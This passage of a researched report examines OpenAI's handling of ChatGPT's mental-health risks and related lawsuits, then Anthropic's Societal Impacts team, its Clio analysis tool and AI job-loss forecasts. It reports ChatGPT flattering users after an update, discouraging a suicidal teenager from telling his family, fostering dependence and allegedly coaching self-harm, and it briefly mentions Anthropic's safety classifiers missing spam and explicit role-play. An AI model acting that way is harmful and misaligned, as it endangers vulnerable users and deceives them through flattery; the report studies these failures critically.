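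| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The figures are also very uncertain. OpenAI explained that detecting something so rare means accepting some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 unaffected users (an invented rate), it would flag about 400,000 people by mistake, most of the first row's total. Such a system also misses some affected people, and mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk.

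The first two rows don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. People had psychosis and suicidal thoughts long before chatbots, and some of them now talk to one. Finding out whether ChatGPT makes these conditions more common would require comparing its users with similar people who don't use it. The third row doesn't need this comparison, because nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But OpenAI counted possible signs of attachment and did not check how each person was getting on with friends or at work.

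### Did the October update help?

When OpenAI published the estimates, it also said the update had cut replies that fell short of its guidelines by about 80% for emotional reliance, and by 65% each for psychosis or mania and for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI measured these reductions itself in recent conversations, compared with the August version of GPT-5. It didn't say how common the bad replies had been, so outsiders can't work out how many people were still receiving them.

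Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult messages. They found 42% fewer undesirable replies about emotional reliance than from GPT-4o, and 39% to 52% fewer across the three subjects. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls these clinicians independent, but they belonged to a network it had set up, whose members also wrote ideal answers and advised the company on its approach.

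The largest improvement was in an automated test graded by a language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), part of the model's safety documentation, reports that the share of acceptable replies about emotional reliance rose from 50.7% for the older model to 97.6% for the newer one. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly, and the gain in ordinary conversations may have been smaller.

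People outside OpenAI also found an improvement. The watchdog group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. The MIT lab behind the earlier trial found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, but weak when people described feeling addicted to a chatbot.

The update probably made ChatGPT's replies safer, but OpenAI and the outside testers judged only the replies. Their results don't show whether users became less dependent or saw more of their friends, which the March trial had tried to measure.

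In the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The goals in an attached memo included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A real 80% cut in harmful replies would easily outweigh the effect of 5% more users. The greater danger was that OpenAI might win those users by making ChatGPT warmer, which is the obvious way to help a chatbot connect with people. Altman had announced in mid-October that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again for people who wanted that. Customers could soon choose its personality.

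### Emotional reliance in pre-release tests

After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release. It still had no test for emotional reliance when it launched GPT-5 that August, so it had to run the new test on the model after launch. In October it promised to include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for future models.

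OpenAI kept that promise with its next release. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported in November that both new models did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the models they replaced. Early measurements from real conversations showed an improvement for one model and a possible decline for the other. OpenAI released both models and said it was investigating.

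Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that the document said very little about what the tests contained. In 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT 5.5* that the results for GPT-5.5 showed no improvement in how the model dealt with mental health.

By August 2026 OpenAI was using a harder test, in which simulated users try over a long conversation to draw the model into bad replies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for that month's new default models, compares them with the version of GPT-5.5 they replaced. With the main new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 1.1% to 3.9% on emotional reliance and from 3.3% to 9.9% on self-harm. OpenAI considered only the self-harm increase statistically significant. It released the models anyway, and said that live experiments had shown no increase in bad replies on either subject.

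Live results may well be a better guide than a deliberately hostile test, and OpenAI said it would look into why the two disagreed. It also published scores that make its new product look worse, which many companies would have avoided. OpenAI now does its research before deciding whether to release a model, but the research would also need a passing score to serve as a release gate. OpenAI gave no emotional reliance score at which it would hold a model back, and it twice released a model after a lower score.

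Most of these tests cover a single conversation, but dependence may develop over hundreds. In May 2026 OpenAI described a method that uses what it calls safety summaries to spot risks that become clear only over time. It applied the method to self-harm and harm to others, but not to emotional reliance.

### The lawsuits

Families were the first to sue. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and took his own life in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued that August. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By late November it faced five wrongful-death suits, and by October 2026 there were dozens of private suits of various kinds, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT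 Harms Teens* (2026).

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) described a ten-count consumer-protection case that seeks to hold Altman personally liable. In September, the state's attorney general asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without safeguards run by third parties, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

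On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, all Republicans except Arizona's, sued OpenAI separately in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or friends. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reported a further allegation, that OpenAI's design encouraged people to spend more time with the chatbot.

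The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want limits on AI that can improve itself, a demand that has little to do with emotional reliance. The suits combine complaints about ChatGPT's effect on its users with complaints about OpenAI's agents breaking into other companies' systems.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It said no system can be perfect and that it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections in August 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that the states' allegations may all concern events before its release. Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new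 protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe product.

A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side, but OpenAI has admitted that ChatGPT flattered people after the April 2025 update, that the company released the update despite testers' doubts, and that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's research found that the heaviest users tended to be more dependent on ChatGPT. The states and families still have to prove that ChatGPT caused particular injuries and deaths, or that OpenAI knowingly misled people about the danger.

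The states also say that the harm was foreseeable. Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told the Times that some of it "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In 2020 Krueger asked an earlier OpenAI model test questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. OpenAI later parted ways with Replika, a companion app that used its technology. This history is good evidence that staff knew vulnerable people might rely on a chatbot, but not that anyone foresaw what the April update would do.

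The March 2025 papers could help both sides in court. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI knew from that month that its heaviest users were more dependent. OpenAI can answer that it looked for harm voluntarily, published what it found and could not establish that ChatGPT was the cause. If the cases reach discovery, lawyers can ask for the Slack messages about HH and figures on how many people came back each day, which would show much more clearly what the company knew when it released the update.

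## Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

Deep Ganguli started Anthropic's Societal Impacts team alone, while the company was still purely a research lab. By December 2025 the team had nine of Anthropic's more than 2,000 staff, according to *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, Field's (2025) profile for the technology news site The Verge. Ganguli described the job as finding "inconvenient truths" about AI that technology companies have reasons not to publicise, and sharing them with Anthropic's leaders and the public. Field wrote that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic's other big competitors had no direct equivalent.

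### From one researcher to nine

In May 2020 Ganguli was research director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 persuaded him that language models would soon change society a great deal, and he didn't want to just watch. His friend Jack Clark, a former OpenAI policy director who had joined Anthropic, hired him to make sure that AI "interacts positively with people".

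Esin Durmus became the team's second member in February 2023, a month before Anthropic launched Claude. Her first paper there looked at whether chatbots' opinions fairly represent people around the world. When the team had three members, it worked with a non-profit on an experiment in which about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans deliberated about rules for a chatbot. Anthropic compared their rules with its own written principles for Claude and made some changes. Saffron Huang, who had co-founded the non-profit, later joined the team.

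At that time, the researchers mostly tested models before release and tried to guess how people would use them. Then thousands of people, and later millions, began using Claude, and the team could not see what they were using it for. Anthropic had the conversations, but its researchers felt that reading them would violate users' trust. They built Clio to learn how people used Claude without reading their conversations.

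### How Clio works

Clio groups and summarises Claude conversations so that researchers can see what people use Claude for without reading individual chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, illustrated the method with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In one of them, somebody wanted a social media caption for a video about why small local businesses should use video marketing. Clio processes a conversation like this in six steps:

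1. Claude reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Here it answered that the user wanted a caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the answers into groups. A large sample can produce thousands of them.
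3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details. The caption request fell into a group called "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".
5. Claude checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description still contains something private.
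6. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings. It put this one under social media content, which in turn came under digital marketing.

Researchers then see a map of titles and numbers. They can colour it by language, for instance, to find out which subjects are more common in Japanese. The method costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations, by the authors' estimate.

To check Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on 20 known subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. The team attributes this partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which also made the artificial conversations worse. The lower figure matters more for research on harm, which depends on such conversations.

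Anthropic relaxes the privacy rules when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It drops the minimum group size and the final check, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. Only a few authorised people may see these results, and some of them may read conversations flagged for breaking Anthropic's rules. The promise that nobody reads the chats therefore applies only when Clio is used for research, not enforcement.

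### The privacy tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy protections on 5,000 real conversations. A Claude model scored text from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). A request for a jingle that named the user's start-up scored 2, and an email inviting relatives to Springfield, Ohio, scored 3. They counted scores of 1 and 2 as private. By this standard, about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of Claude's summaries of single conversations were private. Researchers see the group descriptions, none of which scored below 4.

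That is a good result from a small test. The paper's cost estimate is based on groups of about 100 conversations. If the groups in the privacy test were the same size, its 5,000 conversations would give only about 50 descriptions. Even if 6% of all descriptions leaked something private, a sample of 50 would contain no leaks about one time in 22.

The researchers also relied on a Claude model to detect private details that other Claude models had failed to remove. They tested it on 1,237 descriptions, about half containing invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly. They acknowledge that if Claude misses a detail at one step, it may be more likely to miss it at another.

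Anthropic's test measured how often private details leak by accident. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study by outside researchers, examined the risk of someone deliberately extracting them from summaries like Clio's. A system that rarely leaks private details by accident can still be open to attack, so users need both kinds of test.

### What Clio cannot see

Clio's main limitation is that chat records don't show what people do afterwards. Miles McCain, who built the system, told Field that researchers must "sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be", and that this makes some of the most important problems hard to study.

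Clio is also poor at finding rare harms, partly because of its privacy protections. If one conversation in 100,000 showed somebody becoming delusional (an invented rate), a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 1,000 such conversations daily, but a sample of a million would contain only about ten. With a minimum group size of 50, the example that *CLIOPATRA* gives, Clio would discard those ten or mix them into a larger group. Researchers can get around this by first selecting conversations that show signs of distress and running Clio on those, but they have to know what they are looking for.

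### The misuse that Anthropic's filters missed

The Clio paper described gaps in Anthropic's safety monitoring, which Field counted among the team's most inconvenient findings. Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, to flag harmful conversations. Clio identified a large group of conversations in which many different accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Staff investigated and found a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to produce spam. The filters had missed it. No single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules, and the pattern was visible only across accounts, so a filter that judged conversations one at a time had little to catch.

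Other gaps were more clearly failures. The researchers took 500,000 conversations from two weeks in autumn 2024 and had Claude rate how concerning each one was on a scale of 1 to 5. They then compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the filters had flagged. The two measures mostly rose and fell together (correlation 0.71), so groups where they diverged pointed to possible mistakes.

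The filters had flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for an "uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content", and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic forbids, and wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or were discussing monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. A missed conversation doesn't prove that Claude did harm, because Claude may have refused the request. The comparison also treats Claude's ratings as correct, although the researchers had checked them against human ratings on only 200 conversations.

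Anthropic banned the spam accounts, a network generating explicit role-play, and some accounts reselling access to Claude. According to Field, it also stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse, and McCain said Clio became an important part of the company's safety monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues published the flag rates in December 2024, weeks after the conversations took place. McCain was "pretty surprised" that the team could be so open about the failings. But the paper gives no later rates, so it doesn't show whether the filters improved.

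The episode shows that the team could publish an embarrassing finding quickly and that the company acted on it. But this was a fairly easy test, because the culprits were spammers on free accounts. They brought in no subscription income and used computing power, so Anthropic gave up very little by banning them. It would be harder for the company to publish and act on a finding that its best customers were using Claude too much.

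### How independent the team was

Ganguli told Field that in four years he had never felt unsupported by Anthropic's leaders. Other team members said they'd had no tangible reason to worry. When Ganguli was recruiting Huang and Kunal Handa, who both had offers from MIT, their main worry was that they would be freer to publish unflattering research at a university. He told them that, in his experience, the team could publish such findings even when they revealed something the company needed to fix.

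These assurances are some evidence, but the setting weakens them. Anthropic's press staff stayed with Field throughout her visit and refused to let her see the team's desks or even a photograph of them. Few employees would complain about their bosses in those circumstances. The company must also approve the team's work. Ganguli described how he felt about his leaders, which does not rule out that reviewers softened or delayed a paper.

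The evidence is better on who chooses the questions. Executives rarely assign the team's projects. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, once messaged Ganguli to suggest a study of AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already planning what became the Anthropic Economic Index. This suggests that the team has real freedom, but also that Amodei wasn't following its work very closely. Ganguli did not speak to him regularly but met monthly with Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer.

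The team's weak point was its influence over products, and most members wanted Anthropic to use their research more, both in training its models and in products such as the Claude chatbot and Claude Code. They also had far more ideas than time, with nine people trying to cover elections, jobs, persuasion, education, emotional support and other subjects. A company that kept such a team small would not need to suppress much research, because many awkward studies would never get done. Nothing suggests that Anthropic deliberately kept the team small, and Ganguli hoped to expand it.

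He also acknowledged tension in the company's position. The Atlantic's January 2026 report on Anthropic included his remark about speaking from both sides of the mouth.

### The move into the Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into a new internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute, along with its economic research team and its Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models for dangerous abilities. According to Field's *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, the Institute began with about 30 people, and its head, Clark, expected that number to double every year. Its founding hires included Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, and Zoë Hitzig, who had just left OpenAI.

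Clark's new title was head of public benefit. He had run Anthropic's public policy team for more than five years and handed it to Sarah Heck when he took charge of the Institute. The company's researchers and the staff who deal with governments therefore have different bosses below the chief executive. OpenAI's economists, by contrast, reportedly answered to its head of global affairs. The separation is useful, although Clark knows the company's political interests well.

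In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised that the Institute would use information that only AI builders have, "reporting candidly" on what it learned. Field asked Clark what would happen if the results made the company look bad. He answered that the co-founders had "similar values" about disclosure, and that he and Amodei had agreed the week before that transparency was important even if it brought bad publicity. Clark may well mean it, but the agreement depends on both executives continuing to honor it. Neither the announcement nor the research agenda that followed gives researchers a right to publish or names anyone outside management to settle disputes.

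The Institute doesn't have a fixed share of Anthropic's computing power either. The company reserves some for the main training of its frontier models and divides the rest week by week according to "what seems most important". Clark didn't expect conflicts. Much social-risk research needs little computing power, since Clio uses so little, but the arrangement lets management withhold the computing power a project needs without rejecting the project.

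Clark said he had "no concerns" about funding, because customers "tend to buy trust" and Anthropic regards safety research as "not a cost center but a profit center". This is a sensible reason to expect funding to continue, but a weaker one for research that might reduce customers' trust. A candid report on spammers probably wins more trust than it loses, but a report that Claude makes its heaviest users lonelier might not.

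Anthropic made a similar distinction in October, when it announced a fund that would hold 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps safety research and some other public-benefit work in-house because this work also has "for-profit value". By that logic, the company has little reason to use its own budget for a study that could only reduce sales. The new fund might pay for one, since Anthropic wants it to take bolder approaches to problems such as job losses. But Anthropic's examples are donations to non-profits and payments to particular groups of people, and the company will own the fund outright.

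The best candidate for an independent check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July, Anthropic (2026) noted that the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its management. The company wrote the Institute's agenda with the trust and expects the Institute's work to inform the trust. Letting researchers take a blocked study straight to the trustees would be a strong protection, but the agenda doesn't give them this right.

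Clark and Anthropic's six other co-founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders once the company's shares are listed, according to its prospectus. He can probably defend an unwelcome study better than most heads of research could, and he presumably has more money at stake in the company's success than they do.

### What the Institute has published

Anthropic's *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (2026), the agenda from May, includes two questions that a team seeking only good publicity would probably have left out, since the answers could be awkward. One is whether AI companies could deliberately slow the spread of AI in one part of the economy at a time. The other is how to detect when people are losing the ability to think critically because they defer to AI.

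The agenda also extends Anthropic's earlier argument that safety researchers need close contact with frontier models, applying "the same logic" to research on security, the economy and society. This is plainly right for some of the Institute's subjects. Outsiders can't measure how much of Anthropic's own research AI now does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave the company's figures for that, its oversight of AI agents and its use of computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. The argument is weaker for research on loneliness or critical thinking.

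In Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, Korinek and colleagues modelled the American economy of 2030. In the moderate scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range. In the fastest-growth scenarios, society becomes much richer, but wages and job prospects worsen for knowledge workers, who include many of Claude's users.

By November 2026 the three original teams had 89 posts on Anthropic's website, some from before the Institute existed. The Frontier Red Team had written 38 of these and Societal Impacts 25. The Societal Impacts page featured an analysis of how much freedom people give AI agents, a pilot that gave outside researchers some usage data, and a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI.

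The study of 81,000 users partly addresses Clio's main limitation by asking people about their lives. Clark had told Field in March that Anthropic had spent less time on this than on analysing conversations. But the participants were Claude users who accepted an invitation, so the study would miss most people who had stopped using Claude or were too unwell to take part. It also recorded people's hopes and fears, which are different from effects. None of the three featured projects measured whether Claude makes people lonelier or more dependent, although Ganguli had said in December 2025 that the emotional side of Claude's use would be a priority for the next six months.

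Anthropic has also used the interviews in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). In the foreword, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, quoted a worker in Colombia who had been able to cook with their mother because AI had finished some tasks. The story may be true, but it is the kind an advertiser would pick from 81,000 interviews, and the study had also asked about fears.

The team's stated purpose has moved towards what its members were asking for in 2025. Its page now lists improving Anthropic's models and products as one of its two main aims, and describes turning findings into new tests and changes to Claude's behaviour. The description is too general to link any change in Claude to a particular finding. The agenda is more specific about how the Institute will shape the company's decisions. Its examples are sharing economic data and using research on cyberattacks to decide how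 to release technology, and neither involves Anthropic changing Claude because of its effects on the people who use it.

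## Anthropic's warnings about jobs and its coding tools

Dario Amodei has made some of the AI industry's most alarming forecasts about office work, and his company, Anthropic, sells one of the tools most likely to make them come true. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Three months earlier, Anthropic had released a trial version of Claude Code, which can open the files on a programmer's computer, write code and run it. The dates below come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, and a TIME cover story (2026).

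| Period | Amodei on jobs | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | May: half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years | February: first public release |
| Second half of 2025 | November: discusses the threat to entry-level office jobs on the television programme 60 Minutes | November: a new model can finish tasks on its own. By the end of the year, annualised revenue passes $1 billion |
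| First half of 2026 | January: AI could create an "underclass" without work or on very low wages. May: people may simply produce more. June: lasting job loss may be intrinsic to the technology | February: annualised revenue reaches $2.5 billion |

The wording of the forecast has also shifted. In his January essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI "will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs" over one to five years. Payroll records can show whether half of a group of jobs has gone, but almost any change to a job could count as disruption. For example, a junior lawyer's job would count as disrupted if she kept it but checked Claude's contract drafts instead of writing her own.

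Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, joined Anthropic in September 2024 and wrote a small program to learn how the company's API worked, not to automate anyone's work. When he asked it what music he was listening to, it wrote code to open his music player and find out, which he would not have thought of doing. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, an interview by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, Cherny said Claude Code had written all of its own code for more than six months.

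Cherny's forecast is much more optimistic than Amodei's. He thought the title "software engineer" might start to disappear by the end of 2026, but predicted that a hundred times as many people would write code or direct AI agents that write it. He said some companies would need fewer engineers because each could do more, while others would hire more because they could take on more projects.

Deep Ganguli, who leads the Societal Impacts team, told TIME in early 2026 that he thinks about this tension all the time. He said it felt as if the company might be "speaking out of both sides of our mouths", much as he had told The Atlantic in January. He wasn't admitting that either message was false, since Claude Code may be worth buying and may also put many people out of work, and a company can sincerely believe both. But his remark shows that the person in charge of studying the harm doesn't think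 Anthropic has resolved the conflict.

### From conversations to job tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. Researchers sample conversations, using the same kind of privacy protection as Clio, and software matches each conversation with a task in O*NET, the government list that OpenAI's economists also used. The software then labels how the person worked with Claude, using one of five patterns:

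- In a directive conversation, the user gives an instruction and takes the result.
- In a feedback loop, the user sends the result back for changes.
- In task iteration, the user and Claude develop the work together.
- In validation, Claude checks the user's own work.
- In learning, Claude explains something.

Anthropic calls the first two automation and the other three augmentation, meaning that Claude assists a person who is still doing the work.

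Suppose the owner of a furniture shop pastes an Italian supplier's contract into Claude and writes "translate this document". The software would match her request with a translator's task and label it directive, so the request would count as automation. If she had translated the contract herself and asked Claude to look for mistakes, the request would count as augmentation. Neither label shows whether a translator lost any work, because she may have paid one last year or struggled through with a dictionary.

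On Claude's chat site, augmentation made up 53% of conversations in February 2026, up from 52% in November, PPC Land reported. Business customers who connect their own software to Claude automate more. Automation made up 77% of their use in Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025, but that share had fallen sharply by February, according to the March report (Anthropic, 2026). Part of the fall may come from the counting method, because coding was moving from the chat site to Claude Code, which splits one piece of work into many small requests that are each labeled as a separate task. In the March report, Anthropic also found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs.

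The latest edition, from June, measures how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic (2026) found that the score averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Claude's chat and office products. A typical chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth to produce a blog post, while a typical Claude Code session took a single human instruction. About two thirds of the gap arose because people handed over more of the work on the same kinds of task, and a gap remained when both products ran on the same model. Product design, which Anthropic controls, therefore seems to affect how much work people hand over.

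The split between automation and augmentation doesn't predict job loss well. If an analyst working closely with Claude can do the work of two analysts, all her conversations may count as augmentation, yet her employer may need one fewer analyst. Asking Claude to make an email more casual counts as automation, but it doesn't threaten anyone's job.

Anthropic has tried to fill this gap by surveying users. About 9,700 people responded, and researchers could match their answers with their use of Claude. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and 38% of those people blamed AI. Respondents worried more about junior colleagues, and over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job.

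People who handed the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. They may be right about themselves, since someone who directs AI well can become more valuable while a colleague becomes less valuable. But the sample leaves out infrequent users and people who had stopped using Claude. Only 12% of the people in it were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

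### What Anthropic's engineers fear

In August 2025 the Societal Impacts team studied its own colleagues, who were among the first to adopt these tools. It surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code sessions (Anthropic, 2025). On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for a year earlier at 28% and 20%. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, so much of the gain came from extra projects rather than from doing the same ones with fewer people.

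Several engineers feared losing their skills. They need those skills to catch Claude's mistakes, but they stop practising them when Claude writes the code. One security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented beginner might make and an experienced engineer would reject. A senior engineer said they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned to program the hard way, and that someone starting out now would have to make a deliberate effort to learn as much.

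Claude had also changed how colleagues dealt with one another. Many people now took their questions to Claude first. One senior engineer was sad that junior staff came for help less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster.

Most found it hard to predict their own careers. One described "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another was optimistic in the short term but expected AI to do everything eventually. Others were excited, including one who had discovered they liked what code could do more than writing it.

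The productivity figures are less reliable than the fears people reported. People volunteered for the study and did not answer anonymously, so some may have praised Claude to please their employer. METR has also found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up on code they knew well. The same pressure would have discouraged people from admitting that they felt replaceable, yet some did, and Anthropic published their doubts.

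Later evidence suggests that beginners' jobs were most at risk. In October 2026, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues reported in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as AI agents spread. By August, the agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Hiring managers increasingly wanted independence and judgement, and put less weight on technical expertise.

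Anthropic has been growing so fast that it could still hire many junior people even if they made up a smaller share of its hires. A company that isn't growing would have fewer junior jobs to offer if it hired in the same way. In November, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) described interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring.

### Whether McCrory and Amodei can both be right

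Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay in July 2026 that drew on 18 months of the company's research. Its main finding, as Lichtenberg reported it, was that AI had not noticeably raised unemployment in the United States. McCrory compared people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates (the exposed group) with people whose jobs contain few. If unemployment rose from 3% to 4% in the exposed group and stayed at 5% in the other (made-up figures), AI would be a likely cause. If it rose by a point in both, a general slowdown would be a better explanation. McCrory found that the exposed group had not done worse than the other, and he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

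He said this was because AI's abilities are uneven. Claude handles some tasks in many jobs, but it has not taken over all the tasks of any job in the O*NET database. Complex work still needs people to direct the AI and notice its errors.

Amodei's original window runs from May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, just after the window opened. If McCrory is also right about the year to July 2027, nearly all the damage would have to come in the roughly three years left. That could happen if AI began to improve much faster. McCrory accepts that recursive self-improvement could bring something like the upheaval Amodei fears, though he doesn't expect it soon.

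The two men also rely on different measures. American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one would probably fall outside both of McCrory's groups. If firms keep their analysts but stop hiring new ones, his comparison could show no effect for some time, even as entry-level jobs disappeared. McCrory himself noted that hiring of young people had weakened in the most exposed jobs.

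Amodei's two figures are also somewhat hard to reconcile. If entry-level white-collar jobs made up a tenth of all jobs (an invented share), half of them vanished, and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise by about five points, to roughly 9%. Reaching 20% would take job losses far beyond the entry level.

Both men can be right if firms cut hiring first and the large losses come late in the decade. McCrory's data are much harder to reconcile with the idea that AI is already a "general labor substitute for humans", as Amodei called it in January. They fit better with Amodei's suggestion in May that if AI did 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and produce about ten times as much. That works only if customers want far more of the product and workers have time to adjust.

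Anthropic let its economist publish a finding that undercuts its chief executive's best-known forecast, which is a good sign of the team's freedom. But the economist's conclusion will reassure customers and legislators. Publishing evidence that Claude had already put many people out of work would be a harder test for the company.

### Who would pay for the remedies

In his January essay, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote that businesses can use AI for "cost savings", doing the same work with fewer people, or for "innovation", doing more with the same number. He suggested that Anthropic might gain some time by steering Claude's customers towards innovation, but added that any competitive AI company would have to serve both uses to some extent.

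In June the company published a framework for economic policy. Anthropic (2026) arranged its proposals by how bad unemployment becomes:

| Unemployment | Main proposals | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, top-up pay for people who take worse-paid jobs, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff | Mostly government. Shares in AI companies could help fund the accounts |
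| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments for basic needs, help for the worst-hit industries | Mostly existing public programmes, which would have to grow |
| Above historical peaks | Possibly a basic income or a public wealth fund, and more public jobs in care and teaching | Possibly taxes on capital gains, consumption, digital companies or the use of AI |

Taxpayers would therefore bear most of the early cost. Anthropic wrote that it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but named no amount and said it was not yet ready to advocate specific policies for the worst case. The tax credits could even help its sales by making AI cheaper to adopt for firms that keep their staff.

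A levy on AI use would take money from Anthropic and its customers, but it might not save many jobs. Suppose a firm can replace a $60,000 employee with $10,000 of Claude use. A 20% levy would add $2,000, and the firm would still save $48,000. The levy would have to be 500% to remove the saving. It would have more effect on jobs where the saving was small, and it could raise a lot of money for people who lose their jobs.

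The only proposal that would clearly slow sales is to limit how quickly firms may displace workers. Anthropic would support such rules once disruption reached the 10% level, provided they applied to every firm, since a company that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. That objection to acting alone is reasonable, but it also means Anthropic can keep selling at full speed until a government acts.

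Another weakness is that the rules could take effect too late. American unemployment last reached 10% in 2020, and Anthropic's own research suggests that employers cut hiring before they lay people off. Many graduates might have missed their first jobs by the time unemployment triggered the rules. The framework also tells governments to watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in the workforce, and asks for laws requiring AI companies, including Anthropic, to report how customers use their products and what happens to workers. Those reports could reveal the damage earlier, but the framework doesn't say what level of any other measure should trigger action.

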